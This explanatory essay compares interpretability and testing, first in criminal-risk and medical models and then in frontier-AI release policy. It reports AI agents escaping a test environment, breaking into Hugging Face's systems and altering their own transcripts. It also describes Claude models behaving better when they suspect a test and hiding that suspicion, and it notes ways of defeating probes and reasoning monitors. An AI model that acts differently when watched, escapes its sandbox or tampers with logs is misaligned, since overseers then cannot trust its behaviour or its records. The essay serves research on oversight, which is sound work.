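On data from one Florida county, COMPAS and a set of three rules were about equally accurate. COMPAS uses more than 130 inputs. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of its questionnaires will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). A defendant can check the three rules much more easily.

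Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. Under a weaker version, companies would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Both versions require testing the models against each other, so they add to testing rather than replace it.

The comparison can mislead if the test data contain the same errors as the model. Once doctors correct the asthma score in the pneumonia model, its predictions fit the hospital's records less well. An opaque model that still contains the error could then appear more accurate, and the company could argue that no interpretable model matches it. Rudin's rule would need a way to discount accuracy that comes from a known fault.

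How often interpretable models can match opaque ones depends on the data. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a comparison on 16 drug-research tasks in which the opaque models were slightly more accurate. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) presents a model that comes within 0.2% of a leading opaque model's accuracy across 55 datasets. Each of its predictions is a weighted average of known cases, which a person can inspect. A neural network still determines which cases count as similar, so the model is only partly interpretable. Both results concern data in tables, where Rudin's claim is strongest. Rudin thinks some interpretability is possible for images too, but acknowledges that it is harder to define there.

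### Which faults each method can find

| Fault | Testing | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data share an error | Misses it unless the test data come from a different process | Can reveal it if a reader knows the pattern is wrong |
| Conditions change after release | Finds it if someone tests under the new conditions | Can warn in advance that the model relies on something likely to change |
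| A rare event causes failure | Needs a very large sample | Can reveal it if the model is readable and someone thinks of the event |
| Operators make mistakes or take poor images | Finds it in a realistic trial | Usually misses it |

The pneumonia data also contained a fault that testing could not have revealed, because the test set used the same coding. The graph for heart rate had an odd shape, and Caruana and colleagues discovered that nobody in the data had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Whoever prepared the records had entered normal rates as zero. The problem would have appeared only when a hospital entered a real rate, such as 80, that was absent from the training data.

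Rare events are hard to catch with either explanation or testing. If a fault affects one patient in 5,000, a trial with 819 usable results has about a 15% chance of including at least one such patient. A trial would need about 15,000 patients to have a 95% chance. Rudin describes an air-quality model that Google used during the California wildfires of 2018. It rated the air as good while other models rated it dangerous and people found ash on their cars. Testing the model on ordinary days would give little evidence of how it handled heavy smoke. An expert who could read the model might have spotted the weakness, but only if they had thought to ask about wildfires.

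Explanation and testing work better together. Even if developers don't use an interpretable model in the final product, they can train one on the same data, ask doctors to look for suspicious patterns in it, and then check whether the opaque model has learned them too. The pneumonia team did roughly this when a rule learned by one model led them to distrust another. With images, developers can use a heat map to find a suspicious cue, erase it from several hundred X-rays and measure how much the predictions change.

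## Interpretability in decisions to release frontier AI models

Caruana and colleagues could draw their pneumonia model as a set of graphs and look for mistakes. Nobody can do that with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, because their learned parameters are too numerous and interact in too many ways. Frontier models are also harder to test than the pneumonia model because they can often infer that they are being tested, and may behave better as a result. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model is computing from its internal activity, and some hope this will eventually help decide which models are safe to release.

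### What release depends on now

The AI Act's explanation duties apply to particular high-risk uses, so they don't settle whether a company may release a general-purpose model. For the most capable models, the EU published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025. Signatories commit to testing a model for large-scale risks and deciding, under criteria they set themselves, whether those risks are acceptable. They must then send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies going ahead. The code mentions transparency into a model's written reasoning, but only as one example of an emerging safeguard. California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model.

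Company frameworks have also relied on tests and safeguards. In April 2025 OpenAI tied release to tests for dangerous capabilities and to a model's safeguards. Google DeepMind proposed in February 2025 to monitor models' written reasoning automatically, and acknowledged that it would need another approach once models could reason in ways people can't monitor. None of these rules and frameworks requires a developer to explain what happens inside a model before releasing it.

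Anthropic has come closest. In its first scaling policy, published in September 2023, it suggested that its fourth safety level might require methods that did not yet exist, such as using interpretability to show that a model was unlikely to behave catastrophically. The version in force since July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is organised around a safety roadmap and published Risk Reports, which outsiders may review. In an October 2026 progress update, Anthropic described interpretability methods as "an important part" of how it assesses whether a model behaves as intended. These methods therefore contribute evidence about a model, which is different from setting a standard that the model can fail.

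In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument for release and also decides "what is a good argument". H.R. 7390 has the same weakness, since the carmaker judges its own safety case. Anthropic reduced the weakness in its own policy a little in April 2026, when it let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. However, a critical review restrains a release only if someone has to act on it.

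### Reading a model's reasoning and its internal activity

The easiest evidence to inspect is a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts. Anyone can read it, and another AI system can scan it for signs of trouble. But the model writes it, so it may leave out or misstate what led to the answer or action.

An incident at OpenAI shows both the value and the weakness of written reasoning. In July 2026, AI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes how investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety groups, spent six days at OpenAI and relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had looked for ways to alter those transcripts. METR found small successful alterations in about 7% of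 the transcripts it evaluated and couldn't rule out that it had missed better alterations. Still, OpenAI said the reasoning monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

The investigators couldn't examine the main model's internal activity, because neither they nor OpenAI's researchers could still run it. OpenAI had not intended that model for production, so a pre-release check wouldn't have covered it either. In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) respond to this and similar incidents by arguing that developers should not gain capability at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI.

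Internal activity consists of activations, long lists of numbers that the model computes as it processes text. Researchers can look for a concept in them by comparing two kinds of text. For example, they can record the activations for sentences that describe a scenario as fictional and for sentences that describe it as real, and subtract one average from the other:

d = average activation (fictional) − average activation (real)

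The result, d, is a direction in the model's activations that may correspond to the idea of fiction. A probe measures how strongly the activations on new text point that way, which can show that the concept is present. In steering, researchers change the activations while the model is running. They replace the original activation, a, with a − k × d, where k sets the strength of the change, and check whether the model behaves differently. Steering therefore gives better evidence than probing that the concept affects behaviour.

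A newer method translates activations into ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation, but it doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or easy to understand. A description could therefore help with reconstruction and still mislead a reader, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used other methods to check their main examples.

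### The suspected tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 with a system card, a document describing how the company had tested the model. Henry recounts an experiment from that card in which researchers put the model in 100 scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour. It never took the harmful action, but in more than 80% of the scenarios it wrote that it might be in a test.

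The researchers then looked for directions that might represent this suspicion, including the difference between fictional and real scenarios, and steered the model away from them. The model voiced suspicion less often, and steering it away from some of the directions made it start to misbehave.

| Model | Harmful action taken |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, unmodified | 0% |
| Sonnet 4.5, steered away from suspicion, most settings | 0–5% |
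| Sonnet 4.5, steered away from suspicion, worst settings | 8–9% |
| Its predecessor | about 11% |

Steering in random directions did not have these effects, so disturbing the model was probably not the only cause of the misbehaviour. However, the highest figures come from the worst of several settings, and picking the worst tends to exaggerate the problem.

Anthropic thought that recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, and did not take the result as a sign of scheming. That explanation is more comforting than scheming, but it raises the same problem for a release decision, because real users will often put the model in situations that don't look like tests, where it may behave worse than the original result of zero suggests.

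This was still largely a behavioural test. The researchers used the model's internals to remove a cue and then counted harmful actions, much as developers can erase the word "portable" from X-rays and see whether the predictions change. The experiment showed that the original test had overstated how well the model behaved, but it did not fully explain why the model behaved as it did.

Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5, and the comparison with its predecessor made the result look acceptable. If Anthropic had decided beforehand that no steering direction may produce harmful actions more than 5% of the time, the model would have failed, but it would have passed with a limit set at the predecessor's 11%. An experiment like this could block a release, but only if someone sets the limit before seeing the result and withholds any model that exceeds it.

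Outsiders would also have trouble repeating the experiment. They can question a closed model through its public interface, but steering requires access to the model itself, which the company controls.

### From Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5.2

Sonnet 4.5 mostly said when it suspected it was being evaluated, so a careful reader of its transcripts would have noticed. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in 2026, it was looking for suspicions that the model didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that translated activations revealed cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so, and helped auditors diagnose other behaviours relevant to safety. Anthropic released both models, so the interpretability evidence did not stop either release.

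In the same study, AI agents investigated a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Agents with the translation tool did better than those without it, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. To show that the tool could support release decisions, researchers would also need to test the tool on sound models and count false alarms. Faults that arise by accident may be harder to find than planted ones.

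The system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, published in November 2026, adds a reason to want such tools. It reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, a finding cited in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The update also points to a similar finding by OpenAI, that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, found that visible reasoning is becoming a weaker basis for overseeing AI.

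Lindsey treats the Mythos finding as a reason to improve monitoring, not to hold back a model. Anthropic's interpretability team had long aimed to explain neural networks fully by breaking them into understandable parts. In December 2026 Lindsey announced that the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Explaining networks completely has proved difficult, but turning their internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already bases monitors on tools that do this, though the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

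Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems where researchers can measure progress. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda named the Sonnet 4.5 experiment as an influence.

### Could it become a condition of release?

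*The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is the best-known case for a pre-release check. Amodei imagines something like a brain scan that would probably detect a wide range of problems, including deception, power-seeking and ways around a model's safeguards. Developers would scan a model, train it to correct the problems and scan it again. He expected such scans to become a key part of testing and deploying the most capable models. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, although Amodei bet that a scan that works even on very advanced AI would take 5 to 10 years.

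A scan that finds no problems means little unless it covers most of the model. Amodei writes that Anthropic had found over 30 million concepts in a medium-sized model, but that even a small model may contain a billion or more. On those figures, researchers had found at most about 3% of the concepts. Even if none of these concerned deceiving users, some of the remaining 97% or more might.

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued in 2023 that interpretability was a poor way to detect deception and might give people a false sense of control. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that years of interpretability research had produced disappointing results, and that people should not expect to reduce something as complex as an AI model to simple mechanisms. They preferred to study broad patterns in a model's activity, as meteorologists study weather without following every molecule. The Sonnet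 4.5 experiment is much closer to their approach than to the one they criticise, because the researchers found a useful direction without explaining how the network computed it. Its success is therefore weak evidence against their objection to seeking a full explanation.

Cammarata is more hopeful, proposing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that researchers misread early evidence as showing that networks were hopelessly tangled, and that they can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata works for Goodfire, an interpretability company, and presents this as a working hypothesis. Henry notes that the figures come from preliminary audits. If the hypothesis holds up, it would weaken the argument that these systems are too complex to explain. But someone who knows what each neuron responds to may still not know how billions of them will combine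 in an untested situation.

Nanda argued in 2025 that interpretability won't reliably find a deceptive AI but can still add a layer of defence. In a passage that Henry quotes, Nanda says its signal should be "de-correlated" from the other checks, meaning that it should not fail on the same models. Suppose, for illustration, that behavioural tests catch 80 of 100 unsafe models and reading their internals catches 50. If all 50 are among the 80, the second check catches nothing new, but if the two checks fail independently, it should catch about 10 of the 20 models that the tests missed.

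| Checks before release | Unsafe models missed, of 100 |
|---|---|
| Tests alone | 20 |
| Tests and internals, with independent errors | 10 |
| Tests and internals, where internals catch only models that tests also catch | 20 |
| Weaker tests that catch 50, and internals with independent errors | 25 |

The second row supports Nanda, since even a mediocre extra check can halve the number of unsafe models that get through. In the last row, the company tests less because it now reads the model's internals, and more unsafe models get through than with the original tests alone. This happens even though the company has added a check and can describe its process as more advanced.

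A release requirement might also make the check less reliable. Henry cites work by Bailey and colleagues, who reduced a probe's detection rate to zero when they had access to the probe or control over the model's training. A developer controls training and would have access to any probe it ran itself. If the developer kept adjusting a model until the probe detected nothing, this might remove the bad behaviour, or it might only teach the model to represent it in a way the probe can't detect. An examiner could guard against this by keeping some probes secret until the model was final.

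For now, a rule against releasing models that nobody can explain would block all frontier models, whether or not they are safe. Developers could easily satisfy a rule that asked only for some interpretability work. A useful rule would have to require a more specific result, such as a limit on harmful actions after researchers suppress the model's awareness of being tested.

### Promised understanding as a reason to proceed

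Some critics suspect that companies justify releasing models they don't understand by pointing to the understanding they expect to have later. Proving this would require a document from around the time of a release, such as board minutes or a Risk Report, in which the decision-makers accept a present risk partly because they expect interpretability to deal with it, and don't just express general optimism about the research.

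In his essay, Amodei describes interpretability as lagging behind AI's capabilities and expresses serious concern about deploying very powerful systems without more of it. He suggests that democracies might use part of a lead over China to work on interpretability before proceeding. But he also calls progress in AI "inexorable", so he doesn't propose that companies wait until the research succeeds.

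In his essay, Amodei opposes requiring companies to scan their models "at least at this stage", because the field is immature and it isn't clear what a law should require. He proposes that companies disclose their safety practices instead. This is a sensible objection to a badly specified law. It also leaves a company free to release models while the research continues, and the company may be the best judge of when the research is ready.

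In his essay, Amodei points out that the law keeps opaque models out of some fields, such as mortgage assessment, where lenders have to explain their decisions. He says Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage in industries that place a high value on explanations. Better interpretability could therefore widen the use of AI, as explanation tools already have in lending, whether or not it blocks a release.

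Anthropic's expectations have also changed. In 2023 the company thought interpretability might be required at a higher safety level, and in 2025 Amodei thought it would probably be a key part of deployment. In 2026 interpretability is an important part of an assessment, but the team behind it doesn't consider its tools reliable enough to be a primary defence. Researchers may have found the problem harder than they hoped, so critics can't infer from these changes alone that the earlier hopes were an excuse. The Risk Reports are a good place to look for better evidence, such as a statement that a current risk is acceptable because of interpretability tools that don't work yet.
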